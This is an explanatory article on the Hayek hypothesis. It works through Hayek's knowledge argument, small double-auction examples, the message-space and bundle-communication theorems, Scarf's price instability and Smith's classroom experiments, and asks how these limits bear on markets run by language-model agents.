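# The Hayek hypothesis: can agents who each know little coordinate well, and does it hold for artificial agents?

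## What did Hayek claim, and what is the Hayek hypothesis?

According to the Hayek hypothesis, buyers and sellers who know only their own circumstances realise most of the possible gains from trade, even if there are few of them, they haggle over prices, and nobody directs them. The idea comes from *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Markets as Economizers of Information* (1982), the economist Vernon Smith turned it into a hypothesis that could be tested in a laboratory and named it after Hayek. The traders in those tests were people, but researchers have since replaced them with computer programs, most recently ones that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

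### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Hayek wrote his essay during a long dispute over socialist planning. In 1920 his mentor Ludwig von Mises had argued that a society without market prices for land, machines and raw materials could not work out how to use them sensibly. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where goods piled up. Lange joked that a future planning board should put up a statue of Mises for pointing out the problem. Hayek cites the joke near the end of his essay as one of several signs that the remaining disagreement was more about method than politics.

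Part of the older case against planning was that people would have little incentive to work hard or economise under socialism. Hayek set that problem aside. According to Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*, he went beyond Mises by arguing that planners would lack the information they needed even if incentives were no problem. The economist Robert Sugden (2024), in *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market*, notes that Hayek also sets incentives aside when he discusses markets. Hayek assumes that people in markets seek profit and that anyone may enter, and asks only what they would have to know.

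The essay starts by imagining one mind that knows what everybody wants, how urgently they want it, and all the means that exist to supply it. Finding the best use of those means would then be a matter of logic. Economists had already worked out that, in the best arrangement, the rate at which one good can replace another without loss must be the same in all their uses. If a ton of steel is worth two tons of timber to a shipyard but only one ton to a builder, the builder can trade steel for the shipyard's timber in a way that leaves both better off, so the original arrangement was not the best one.

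Hayek denies that any society faces this problem, because no one has all the facts. Separate people hold scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces of them, and the difficulty is to use knowledge that nobody has as a whole. Since every firm that decides what to produce is planning, he thinks the choice is whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should plan for themselves. He calls the second arrangement competition. He would judge the two by which makes fuller use of the knowledge that exists.

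That depends on the kind of knowledge. A panel of well-chosen experts might well have the best scientific knowledge. But Hayek describes another kind, knowledge of the particular circumstances of "time and place", such as knowing that a machine is standing half-used or that there is surplus stock to draw on when deliveries fail. A shipper who fills tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty makes a living from such knowledge. Hayek thought his fellow economists were wrong to look down on it, because it is as useful to society as knowing a better technique.

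Hayek argues that the shipper could report what he knows to the board only as statistics. Statisticians get their totals by lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and the decision may depend on exactly those details. The details also go out of date quickly. He even claims that economic problems arise only because of change, since nobody would need a new plan if everything went on as expected. He concludes that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision.

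This creates another difficulty, since the man on the spot knows his own business but little about the rest of the world, where almost anything that happens might bear on what he should do. Hayek marvels at "how little the individual participants need to know", and illustrates this with tin. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, whether because a new use for it turns up or because a source disappears. The few people who know of the event directly respond, and the price rises. Other users see the price and use less. That raises the demand for substitutes, then for substitutes of the substitutes, and so on through everything made with any of them. Hardly any of the people who adjust have heard of the original event, and they don't need to. All that matters to each is how much harder tin has become to get relative to the other things he uses, and he can see that from the price.

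Hayek thinks the adjustment is probably never perfect, and he is content if tens of thousands of people move in the right direction. He also grants that prices guide people less well as they become more rigid. But he sets a demanding standard for explaining how the adjustment happens. One has to show how people with partial knowledge reach the best outcome by dealing with one another. It is no use proving that the facts would determine that outcome if a single mind had them all. His essay describes such a process but does not demonstrate it, and it contains no model or data.

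### A market with eight traders

To check whether traders reach the competitive equilibrium, an observer has to know what that equilibrium is, and in a real market no observer does. Researchers can solve this problem by building a market small enough to work out the equilibrium on paper.

In a simple example, four buyers and four sellers can each trade one unit of an identical good. The buyers' values, meaning the most each would pay, are 10, 8, 6 and 4. The sellers' costs, meaning the least each would accept, are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Economists call both values and costs reservation prices. When a buyer and a seller trade, they create a surplus equal to her value minus his cost, and the price only determines how they share it. If the buyer with value 10 buys from the seller with cost 3, the surplus is 7. She gains 4 and he gains 3 at a price of 6, while she gains 1 and he gains 6 at a price of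 9.

Someone who could see all eight numbers would have the buyers with values 10 and 8 trade with the sellers with costs 3 and 5. The surplus would be 18 minus 8, or 10, which is the largest possible. A third trade would lower it by 1, because the next buyer values the good at 6 and the next seller's cost is 7.

If everyone faces the same price of 6.50, the two buyers who value the good most want to buy and the two sellers with the lowest costs want to sell. A price at which the quantity buyers want equals the quantity sellers offer is a competitive equilibrium, and here any price between 6 and 7 is one. In *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*, Pennanen (2026) describes the general case, in which buying offers are ranked from the highest down, selling offers are ranked from the lowest up, and the market clears where the two curves cross. If the curves overlap along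 a vertical stretch, every price on that stretch clears the market.

Allocative efficiency is the surplus that traders realise as a share of the largest possible surplus. Suppose the buyer with value 10 trades with the seller with cost 7, the buyer with value 8 with the seller with cost 5, and the buyer with value 6 with the seller with cost 3. Each trade yields 3, so the total is 9 out of a possible 10, and efficiency is 90%. Nobody loses by trading, but some surplus is wasted because the buyer with value 6 and the seller with cost 7 should have stayed out. They could not both have traded at one common price, because the seller needs at least 7 and the buyer will pay at most 6. Efficiency can be much lower even when every trader gains. If the buyers with values 10, 8, 6 and 4 trade with the sellers with costs 9, 7, 5 and 3 respectively, each trade yields only 1, and efficiency is 40%.

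In many of the experiments, the traders themselves produce a price such as 6.50 through a double auction. In the spoken version, buyers may freely announce bids or accept sellers' offers, and sellers may freely announce offers (often called asks) or accept buyers' bids (Williams, Vannoni and colleagues, 1991, *Competitive Market Institutions*). In the model of *Fast Convergence in the Double Oral Auction* (2015), a trader knows only her own valuation and the bids and offers that others have made.

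In one possible round of the eight-trader market, the seller with cost 5 opens by asking 9, and the buyer with value 8 bids 4. The seller with cost 3 then asks 7, and the buyer with value 10 accepts without knowing how much lower the seller could have gone. After seeing a unit sell at 7, the buyer with value 8 raises her bid to 6, and the seller with cost 5 accepts. The remaining buyers have values of 6 and 4 and the remaining sellers have costs of 7 and 9, so no further trade can benefit both sides. The two trades, made at different prices, realise the full surplus of 10, although each trader started out knowing only one of the eight values and costs. The round could easily have gone differently. For example, deals at prices of 8, 6 and 4 might have produced the three trades that yield a surplus of only 9.

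Experiments differ in how they set the price when a bid and an ask cross. *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* (2026), which uses data from 104 markets that Ikica and colleagues ran, describes three rules: the earlier offer sets the price; the price falls at random between the two offers; or the buyer pays her bid, the seller gets his ask and the market maker keeps the difference. Trade can also be periodic instead of continuous. In the version that Pennanen analyses, the market collects offers during a bidding period and then clears them together.

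### Smith's hypothesis and its rivals

Smith complained that economists had plenty of theories but few ways of choosing among them by evidence. The theories he compared here all predict efficient markets, but they differ over what conditions a market needs to be efficient. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis* (Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, 2022) sets out the three positions.

Under the price-taking hypothesis, which underlies the standard theory of general equilibrium, markets are efficient when there are so many traders that none can noticeably move the price. Each trader then takes the price as given and needs to know nothing about the others. The complete-knowledge hypothesis, which comes from bargaining theory, doesn't require many traders, but it does require them to know demand and supply before they begin. Under Smith's Hayek hypothesis, there can be few traders, and each buyer needs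 to know only her own value and each seller only his own cost.

In the eight-trader market, both rival explanations require a lot. Under price-taking, a buyer with value 8 would see a price of 6.50 and buy. But with only three other buyers, she has good reason to open with a bid of 4, and somebody would first have to post the 6.50, which nobody does in a double auction. Pennanen points out that prices there are an output of the mechanism, and by the time a trader observes the price of a deal, the chance to trade at it has gone. Complete knowledge would require giving each trader all eight traders' values and costs. She could then work out the price range from 6 to 7 herself and would only have to bargain over where in that range she trades.

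Al-Ubaydli and colleagues break the hypothesis down into conditions. Traders realise a large proportion of the possible gains even if:

1. the number of traders is small;
2. traders can set prices;
3. they know their own preferences, but have only patchy and unreliable information about the rest of the market;
4. they may or may not have rational expectations (roughly, beliefs free of systematic mistakes) or common knowledge of market conditions;
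5. there is no centralised market orchestrator.

The last condition has to exclude a centre that directs traders but allow one that applies trading rules. A double auction has a centre, either an auctioneer who recognises bids or a computer that lists offers and matches them, but this centre does not know traders' values and costs and cannot tell them what to do. If the condition excluded every centre, the double auction, which supplied much of the supporting evidence, would not count as a test of the hypothesis.

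Definitions have also changed on whether prices must reach equilibrium. Al-Ubaydli and Boettke (2010), in *Markets as economizers of information*, took the hypothesis to predict both equilibrium prices and the gains from trade, whereas the later version predicts only the gains. A market can realise all the gains without reaching an equilibrium price. In the eight-trader market, for example, two trades at 5.50 would realise the whole surplus at a price below the equilibrium range. Davis and Williams (1991), in *The Hayek Hypothesis in Experimental Auctions*, observed a similar pattern with real traders. They ran twelve markets in which two of the five sellers could profit by withholding supply, and found that traders extracted most of the gains while prices generally stayed above the competitive level.

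Hayek doesn't say how large "a large proportion" is. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that laboratory researchers have settled on 90% or above, a convention they call informal and arbitrary. The three-trade outcome would just pass. The percentage also depends on the traders' values and costs. If the seller with cost 7 had a cost of 6.10 instead, the same superfluous trade would waste a tenth of a point and efficiency would be 99%, even though the mistake is essentially the same. A figure of 90% or 95% is hard to interpret without knowing what efficiency a thoroughly careless procedure would reach in the same market.

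### What the laboratory version leaves out

Before an experimental market opens, the experimenter assigns each buyer a value and promises to pay her the difference between that value and the price she pays. Economists call such preferences induced. Induced preferences let researchers calculate efficiency, but they are also the furthest departure from Hayek, who thought that people work out how much they value things partly through competition itself. Smith set this difference aside, arguing that much of what Hayek proposed should apply in principle even when an experimenter supplies the preferences. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues follow Smith and describe their hypotheses as Smithian interpretations of Hayek.

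Beckmann and Werding (1994), in *Markets and the Use of Knowledge*, think Smith's version of the hypothesis loses a considerable part of Hayek's argument. They find three claims in Hayek's work and object that Smith keeps only the first. The first is that competitive markets exhaust the gains from trade. The second is that competition leads people to decide as if they had all of society's information, and spares society the cost of collecting it. The third is that competition gives people a reason to find out new things, and prices show them where to look.

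Hayek's claim about finding things out comes mainly from a 1968 essay, where he describes competition as a "discovery procedure". The knowledge he has in mind there is largely an ability to find out particular circumstances, which people can use only once the market has shown them what others want. He doubted that experiments could test this, because nobody can predict what a discovery procedure will discover, and in a laboratory the observer already knows. The objection is fair, since anyone who computes the efficiency of the eight-trader market has to know what all the traders know, and Hayek said no single mind does. Sugden observes that even the 1945 essay covers only part of what discovery involves, because the people in it mostly respond to prices, unlike the manufacturer described by the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who has to anticipate his customers' tastes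 before any price reveals them.

Two other differences get less attention. For Hayek, the economic problem is adapting to change, but in the setting Williams and colleagues describe, supply and demand stay the same for at least two or three trading periods, which gives traders time to learn. Hayek also compared markets with planning, whereas efficiency measures how close a market comes to the best possible outcome. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest a test closer to Hayek's comparison, in which a committee sets the price and an experimenter varies what its members know and what they stand to gain. That test would interest anyone who wants to give the planning board's job to a single AI system.

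These omissions mostly make the test easier. Hayek's larger claims would be in serious doubt if traders with fixed values could not find the gains from trade in an unchanging market, but success there would not settle those claims.

### Knowledge, reasoning and scope of action

Hayek's essay is about agents who each know little. People often summarise it more broadly, as having shown that limited agents can coordinate, but agents can be limited in other ways too.

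The buyer with value 8 has limited knowledge: she knows only her own value and some of the bids and asks. Her reasoning may also be limited. Even with a list of all eight reservation prices, she may fail to see that two trades are best, or to work out how low she can bid without losing the unit to a rival. If she knew everything and reasoned perfectly, her scope of action would still be limited, because the rules allow her only to buy one unit. She could not order the buyer with value 6 to stay out or make the seller with cost 5 sell.

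Hayek does touch on reasoning when he says that even a mind with all the data would need something like prices, a numerical index for each scarce resource, to avoid solving the whole problem again after every small change. But his "man on the spot" is good at his job, like the manager who struggles every day to keep costs down or the dealer who spots a price difference between two towns. Nothing in the essay implies that an incompetent shipper would do as well with the same prices. Whether market rules can make up for poor reasoning is a separate question, and evidence on it has to come from traders who reason poorly.

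The distinction matters more once the traders are artificial. A language-model agent is a program that sends a large language model a description of its situation and acts on the reply. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) points to limits particular to such agents, including context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and the cost of each token, the small unit of text in which models read and write. Neither is purely a limit on knowledge or purely a limit on reasoning. A short context window keeps facts from the agent, and a tight token budget may cut its reasoning short. Local knowledge also means something different for these agents. Two agents that run on the same model share everything the model learned in training, so their knowledge differs only by the text each has received since.

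*Economy of Minds* (2026), a system by the Harvard doctoral student Zhenting Qi, Yilun Du and collaborators, applies Hayek's question to agents of this kind. It describes each agent as having two of the limits together, "partial observations, and bounded computations". In the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, Qi asks whether a population of individually limited agents can organise into a stronger system. If so, that would be a result about collective intelligence, which means that a group does better on some stated measure than its members could alone. *Superminds Test* (2026) makes this definition more precise by requiring the group to outperform its best single member.

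Collective intelligence in this sense differs from allocative efficiency. A trader acting alone in the eight-trader market earns nothing, so any profitable trade beats the best member working alone. Even the pairing that wastes 60% of the surplus would count as collectively intelligent. Similarly, a team of agents could outperform its best member on a set of problems and still leave most of them unsolved.

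## Why could prices carry enough information?

Hayek's tin users could manage with little more than a price. But his essay doesn't measure how much information prices save, or show that no other arrangement could manage with less. Economists began to address these questions in 1960, when Leonid Hurwicz described markets and central planning within one mathematical framework. He treated any economic system as an exchange of messages, which made it possible to compare systems by how large their messages have to be.

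### Counting the numbers in a message

*The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (Mount and Reiter, 1974) summarises Hurwicz's model, in which each agent starts by knowing only her own circumstances, such as her tastes and her stock of goods. Agents exchange messages, and a fixed rule turns the final messages into trades. A system preserves privacy if each agent responds to messages using only her own knowledge. A system's informational size is roughly how many separate numbers a final message contains. A planning board that collects a full description of everybody also fits the model, but its messages are very long.

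The count would be meaningless if agents could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.13 and 0.24 become 0.1234. Theorists rule this out by requiring, in one form or another, that messages vary smoothly with agents' circumstances. A tiny error in a packed number can greatly change the two numbers recovered from it.

Suppose a baker has 6 loaves and 4 bottles of wine, and a vintner has 2 loaves and 12 bottles. Whatever the price, the baker wants to hold a quarter of her wealth in bread and the rest in wine, while the vintner wants to hold three quarters of his in bread. Economists call these Cobb-Douglas preferences. At a price of 2 bottles per loaf, each person's goods are worth 16 bottles. The baker therefore wants 2 loaves and the vintner wants 6, so she sells him 4 loaves for 8 bottles and the market clears.

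Two numbers describe this outcome, the price (2 bottles per loaf) and the number of loaves the baker gives the vintner (4). At that price, she gets 8 bottles in return. Each of them can check that this is their best available trade at that price without knowing anything about the other's tastes.

With N traders and L goods, there are L − 1 relative prices. Each trader except the last adds another L − 1 numbers for her purchases and sales, because her budget fixes her trade in the remaining good. The last trader adds none, because total purchases must equal total sales. The message therefore contains (L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1) = N(L − 1) numbers.

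If the baker and the vintner sent everything to a centre instead, each would report two stocks and one share, or six numbers in all. With 100 traders and 50 goods, the price message has 4,900 numbers and the full report has 9,900. This reduction is smaller than Hayek's essay might lead one to expect, and it disappears if the centre already knows everyone's stocks, because the shares alone come to 4,900 numbers. Somebody who knows the stocks and sees the baker end up with 2 loaves and 12 bottles at a price of 2 can work out that her share for bread is a quarter, so in this case the price message reveals her tastes completely.

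The difference in length grows when tastes are more complicated. If describing each trader's tastes took 1,000 numbers, the full report would contain 105,000 numbers, including the stocks, while the price message would still contain 4,900. The price message stays that short for a large class of economies with convex preferences, meaning roughly that people like a mixture of two equally good baskets at least as much as either basket.

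Mount and Reiter proved that no process can use fewer numbers than the price system if it preserves privacy, satisfies a smoothness condition and always reaches an efficient outcome, one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Hurwicz independently reached a similar result. The proof only has to consider traders with fixed-share tastes, since any process that works for a wider range of tastes must also work for these.

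Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, went further, showing that the competitive process is the only efficient one with messages this short, if one also requires that nobody ends up worse off than without trading and strengthens the smoothness condition. Without the first requirement, other processes can match it. For instance, if every trader doubled the weight she puts on bread and then traded as usual, the messages would be just as short and the outcome would still be efficient, but it would differ from the competitive one. Jordan also considers a process that maximises a particular measure of social welfare while leaving nobody worse off. It needs at least NL numbers, or 5,000 in the example with 100 traders.

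These theorems make a good part of Hayek's claim precise, but they depend on how one defines informational size. Walker's *On the informational size of message spaces* shows that Mount and Reiter's result holds under some definitions, including the one he finds most appealing, but fails under others. The theorems also concern checking an outcome rather than finding it, so they don't explain how anyone arrives at the price of 2. As Segal (2006) puts it, the competitive equilibrium verifies that an allocation is efficient with the fewest numbers.

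### Two buyers and two sellers

The baker and the vintner take the price as given, although each is half the market. Smith's hypothesis rules out that assumption, so explaining it requires a theory in which traders choose their own bids and asks and try to get a better price. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues find one in work by Dubey, Simon and Benassy from around the time of Smith's 1982 paper.

In their version of the model, each trader submits prices and quantities to a clearinghouse. The bids and asks form a Nash equilibrium if no trader could do better by changing only her own. According to the Dubey-Simon-Benassy theorem, if at least two buyers and two sellers trade in the competitive equilibrium, the Nash equilibria with any trade produce exactly the competitive outcomes. (There is always another Nash equilibrium in which nobody trades, because a serious offer is pointless if nobody else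 makes one.) For goods that come in whole units, *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders* gives the easier-to-check condition that at least two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade at every competitive price.

The eight-trader market from the previous section meets this condition because of the buyers with values 10 and 8 and the sellers with costs 3 and 5. Suppose that only the buyer with value 10 and the seller with cost 3 trade, at a price of 6. The buyer with value 8 could take the unit by bidding 6.10, and the seller with cost 5 could take the sale by asking 5.90. No price would keep both rivals out, since it would have to be at least 8 and at most 5. Two trades at 5.50 would not be an equilibrium either, since the buyer with value 6 could gain by bidding 5.60. A lone buyer and a lone seller have no such rivals, and may lose gains from trade by bargaining too hard.

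The theorem's weakness is that it assumes, in effect, that traders are fully informed. If both of those buyers bid 6.50 and both of those sellers ask 6.50, none of the four can do better by changing an offer. But the theorem doesn't explain how the buyer with value 8 would know to bid 6.50 when she knows only her own value. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues acknowledge that their formal argument covers only the parts of the hypothesis about small numbers and setting prices, and that the equilibrium concept doesn't formally allow for the rest.

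*Competitivity in Auction Markets* (Friedman and Ostroy, 1995) argues that repetition can make up for traders' lack of information about each other. If the same eight traders meet every day with the same values and costs, a buyer who saw units sell at 6.50 yesterday can bid about 6.50 today without knowing the others' values or costs.

Repetition helps less when circumstances have just changed, because yesterday's price is then out of date. Theorists have also modelled double auctions in which traders know only the probabilities of various values and costs. In these models, full efficiency requires infinitely many traders. Smith's hypothesis is only that traders capture a large proportion of the gains, so this result doesn't refute it. But the theorem for small numbers of traders assumes they are informed, so it bears on uninformed traders only if they trade repeatedly.

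Experiments suggest that traders' limited information may matter less than market power, the ability of a trader to profit by moving the price. In *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders*, people with limited information acted as if they had complete information. In *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction*, prices still converged to the competitive level when traders had complete information, but market power consistently pushed prices away from that level, with or without complete information.

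### When one price per item is not enough

The message-space theorems assume that goods are divisible and preferences are convex. Neither assumption holds for radio licences, since a company can't buy a third of a licence and may want one region only if it also gets the neighbouring one.

Suppose a government has two licences to allocate. A national company would pay 3 million for the pair and nothing for one alone. A local company would pay 2 million for either licence and has no use for a second. The national company should get both, because 3 is more than 2. To keep the local company from buying, each licence has to cost at least 2 million, but then the pair costs at least 4 million and the national company won't buy it. So no prices for the individual licences lead to the best allocation. Setting a different price for the pair solves the problem. If the pair costs 2.5 million and either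 licence alone costs 2.1 million, the national company buys the pair and the local company buys nothing.

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) covers the case with more items. It proves that any procedure that finds an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it, even if the procedure doesn't appear to use prices. These prices may be for whole bundles and may differ between bidders. If bidders' values can follow any pattern, apart from a few mild restrictions, exact efficiency requires communicating at least one number for every possible bundle.

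Thirty items can form 1,073,741,823 non-empty bundles (2³⁰ − 1), because each item is either in a bundle or out of it. Reading out one number for each bundle, at one per second, would take 34 years. Pricing the items separately would take only 30 numbers.

The proof uses pairs of bidders whose values exactly offset each other, so that every division of the items has the same total value. A small change in the value of one bundle could then make one division better or worse than the rest, so the messages have to specify the value of every bundle. This takes as much communication as sending one bidder's entire valuation to the centre, so prices no longer save any communication, as they did in the earlier example.

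The problem arises even when no items are worth more together. Nisan and Segal show that the number of messages still grows exponentially when each additional item is worth less to a bidder the more she already has. One price per item is enough when items are substitutes in a strict sense, roughly that raising the price of one item never makes a bidder drop another.

Settling for less than full efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce the communication needed. With two bidders, selling all the items as a single lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half the maximum possible value, but guaranteeing any more than half still takes exponentially many messages. For 40 items, Nisan and Segal put the minimum at about 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of continuous typing.

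These are worst cases. Nisan and Segal think designers should have to show for which kinds of values an auction for bundles works well, but they don't conclude that such auctions are useless. Simple procedures can do fairly well for some kinds of values. If additional items are worth less and less, for example, selling the items one at a time, each to the bidder who gains most from it, secures at least half of the largest possible value. With two bidders and 30 items, this takes only 60 numbers.

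### Costs that no price carries

Traders who care only about what they receive ignore externalities, which are effects on other people that the price leaves out. Suppose producing each unit in the eight-trader market creates smoke that costs a neighbour 4. The traders still make two trades and gain 10 in total, and an experimenter who counted only their gains would report an efficiency of 100%. But the neighbour loses 8, so the total gain is only 2. A single trade between the buyer with value 10 and the seller with cost 3 would give a larger total gain of 7 − 4 = 3.

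The neighbour places no bids, so the price doesn't reflect her loss. A tax of 4 per unit would stop the second trade, but whoever sets the tax has to find out that the damage is 4. Mount and Reiter mention an example by Hurwicz in which reaching an efficient outcome despite an externality requires messages with more numbers than usual, unless agents use the digit-packing trick. So a system can take such damage into account, but it has to carry information that ordinary prices don't.

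### Prices that never settle

None of these theorems explains how a market gets to equilibrium. In the traditional account, the price of a good rises when people want more of it than there is and falls when they want less. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) constructs a small economy in which these price changes never lead to equilibrium.

There are three consumers and three goods. The first consumer owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. The second owns one unit of good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3 in equal amounts. The third owns one unit of good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1 in equal amounts. If all three prices are equal, each consumer sells half a unit of their own good and buys half a unit of the other good they want, and every market clears. This is the only equilibrium.

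Let the prices start at 2, 1 and 1. The first consumer can afford two thirds of a unit each of goods 1 and 2. The second can afford half a unit each of goods 2 and 3, and the third can afford a third of a unit each of goods 3 and 1. Total demand is 1 for good 1, 7/6 for good 2 and 5/6 for good 3. Good 1 is overpriced, but its price doesn't move at first. Good 2 becomes more expensive because the owner of good 1 is rich and wants good 2. That makes the owner of good 2 richer, which pushes up demand for good 3, and so on around the circle.

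Scarf let each price change at a rate equal to the excess of demand over supply, and showed that the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices then stay constant. Here the sum of squares is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the product is 2. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 would each be about 1.41, and their product would be about 2.83. Since the product stays at 2, the prices can never become equal.

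Scarf suggested that real markets might be unstable in this way, that the assumed rule for changing prices might be wrong, or that such combinations of tastes might not occur in reality. He also built examples with less extreme tastes and concluded that instability was probably fairly common. But economists already knew that prices settle if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good raises demand for every other. Hayek's tin example is close to this case, because it relies on people switching from tin to its substitutes.

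Kumar and Shubik (2004) found that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one rule for changing prices and stable under another. But prices can circle even without Scarf's rule. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), people traded in double auctions, where nobody adjusts prices by formula. The auctions were set up to match Scarf's example. Average prices from one period to the next circled in the predicted direction when the model predicted circling, and converged when it predicted convergence.

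### Which limits bind artificial agents?

Nisan and Segal's bound applies to artificial agents too. It concerns how much agents must communicate, so better reasoning doesn't get around it, and it holds even if every bidder is truthful. Computers send messages much faster than people, and at four bytes each, the numbers for 30 items take up about 4 gigabytes. That is manageable today, although Nisan and Segal called it beyond any human or machine. But each additional item doubles the total, and 60 items would need more than a billion billion numbers. Language-model agents would struggle with far fewer items, since writing a billion numbers takes at least a billion tokens.

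Artificial agents may be easier to keep honest than people. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, show that a system generally needs more messages when agents choose them strategically. A developer who controls all the agents could try to make them report truthfully and so avoid the extra messages. This is harder if the agents work for rival owners.

Externalities are no easier for artificial agents to handle. A trading program that maximises its owner's profit leaves out the harm that smoke does to a neighbour, just as a profit-seeking owner would. A developer who controls all the programs can make them count the damage, but she must first learn how large it is. Scarf's problem also remains, because prices would still circle if the programs followed his rule, however fast they ran. Their designer can choose a different rule, but would need to know that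 it works for the tastes in that market.

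## Do markets of people bear the hypothesis out?

None of these theorems shows that traders who know only their own values or costs will realize most of the gains from trade. To learn whether they do, researchers have to run markets and observe the results. Smith began doing this in 1955, long before he named the Hayek hypothesis. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) describes ten markets he ran in classrooms, mostly with undergraduates.

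### Smith's classroom markets

Each buyer held a card with her value for one unit of a fictitious good, and each seller held a card with his cost. Nobody saw anyone else's card. They traded by spoken double auction, raising a hand to call out a bid or an ask, and each pair that made a deal sat out the rest of the period. When offers stopped leading to deals, usually after five to ten minutes, Smith closed the market and opened a new period with the same cards. He told traders to think of the gap between the price and the number on their card as profit, but he didn't pay it out.

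The economist Edward Chamberlin had already run a similar experiment with students at Harvard, who walked around the room and bargained in pairs for a single period. They typically made more trades than would occur at the competitive equilibrium. Smith had traders address the whole room instead, and he repeated the market over several periods because he could imagine them reaching equilibrium only if they had a chance to learn.

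In Smith's first market, 11 buyers had values from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers had costs at the same 11 amounts. The competitive equilibrium is six trades at $2.00, for a total surplus of $7.50. The rules also allowed each buyer to trade with the seller whose cost equaled the buyer's value, in which case all 22 people would have traded and no one would have gained anything.

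| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Average price | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 | $2.03 |
| Dispersion of prices around $2.00 | 11.8% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 3.5% |

Dispersion here is the standard deviation of prices around the equilibrium price, as a percentage of that price. The standard deviation fell from about 24 cents to 7 cents, with a small rise in the fourth period.

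Smith reported prices and trades rather than efficiency, but his figures let us calculate efficiency for the last two periods. In period 4, one buyer and one seller who should have stayed out made trades. Every price in the experiment was between $1.70 and $2.25, so they must have been the buyer with value $1.75 and the seller with cost $2.25. Their trades cost the group 50 cents of a possible $7.50, so efficiency was 93%. In period 5, the right six buyers and six sellers traded, and efficiency was 100%.

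Prices moved strongly towards equilibrium in eight of the ten markets. In one of these, every seller would have accepted $4.00 or less, but at least 17 buyers were competing for 12 units and the equilibrium price was $10.75. None of the traders knew how scarce the good was, yet the average price rose from $5.29 in the first period to $7.17, $9.06 and then $10.90. Three buyers who would have been priced out at equilibrium got a unit in the first period, and none did in the fourth.

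Smith also changed demand partway through some experiments, which brings them closer to Hayek's concerns. A graduate class in economic theory had produced the steadiest prices, with dispersion below 1% from the second period on. When Smith gave its buyers higher values, prices rose past the new equilibrium, and two sellers who should have stayed out made sales. By the next period these mistaken trades had stopped and prices were closer to the new equilibrium. Another group adjusted to a rise in demand without these problems.

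In one of the two markets that missed equilibrium, every seller had the same cost, $3.10. The equilibrium price was therefore also $3.10, which would have left the sellers with no profit. They held out for more, and prices settled about 20 cents higher, even after Smith reduced demand. He suspected that this happened because no real money was involved. When he ran the same design with cash profits and an extra 5 cents for each trade, every deal in the third period was at $3.10.

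The other failure occurred when Smith allowed only sellers to call out prices, as in an ordinary shop. In the first period, five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, above the equilibrium price of $2.25, and then saw others buy for as little as $2.00. After that they refused high asks. Prices stayed below equilibrium, and dispersion rose from 2.9% in the second period to 7.0% in the fourth. Once Smith let buyers call out bids as well, prices moved back towards equilibrium. The traders and their cards were the same throughout, so this is early evidence that the trading rules matter as well as the traders, though it comes from a single group.

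Smith therefore concluded that small markets tend strongly towards equilibrium as long as traders cannot collude and everyone can hear all bids, offers and deals.

### More information and more classrooms

When Smith proposed the Hayek hypothesis in 1982, he had many more laboratory markets to draw on, and he judged that they supported it. In work from the same year, Williams and colleagues took it for granted that double auctions converge with different numbers of traders, different supply and demand, and different trading rules, and also when supply and demand shift. They ran 48 further experiments to test whether sealed-bid auctions are equally robust. In later surveys, the double auction generally ranks ahead of other institutions in both speed of convergence and efficiency.

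Smith also tested the complete-knowledge hypothesis by letting traders see all the values and costs. Prices converged more slowly than when each trader knew only her own. Perhaps traders who can see what the others stand to earn hold out for a fairer share. But *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* found that prices converged under complete information in markets where the equilibrium gave traders extremely unequal earnings. Together, the two results count strongly against the idea that traders need to know supply and demand in advance, though it's less clear whether knowing them does any harm.

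Most of these experiments were small. Colin Camerer told Caltech that earlier market experiments had covered many countries and age groups, but with designs that were not quite the same. To avoid both problems, he and his colleagues pooled some 2,000 classroom experiments in *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020). Teachers had run the experiments on MobLab, an app with standard versions of well-known economic games. The pooled data showed that double auctions gave highly reproducible results, with prices and quantities close to equilibrium.

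The students had no money at stake, according to the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Supply and Demand Model Predicts Behavior in Thousands of Experiments* (2020). Their closeness to theory in the double auction still needs some explanation other than playing along with what their economics course had taught them, because students in the same data didn't follow theory in the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Simple theory predicts that the first player will offer next to nothing and the second will accept, but students all over the world departed from that prediction in the same ways. The rules of the double auction are an obvious candidate for why behavior there was closer to theory.

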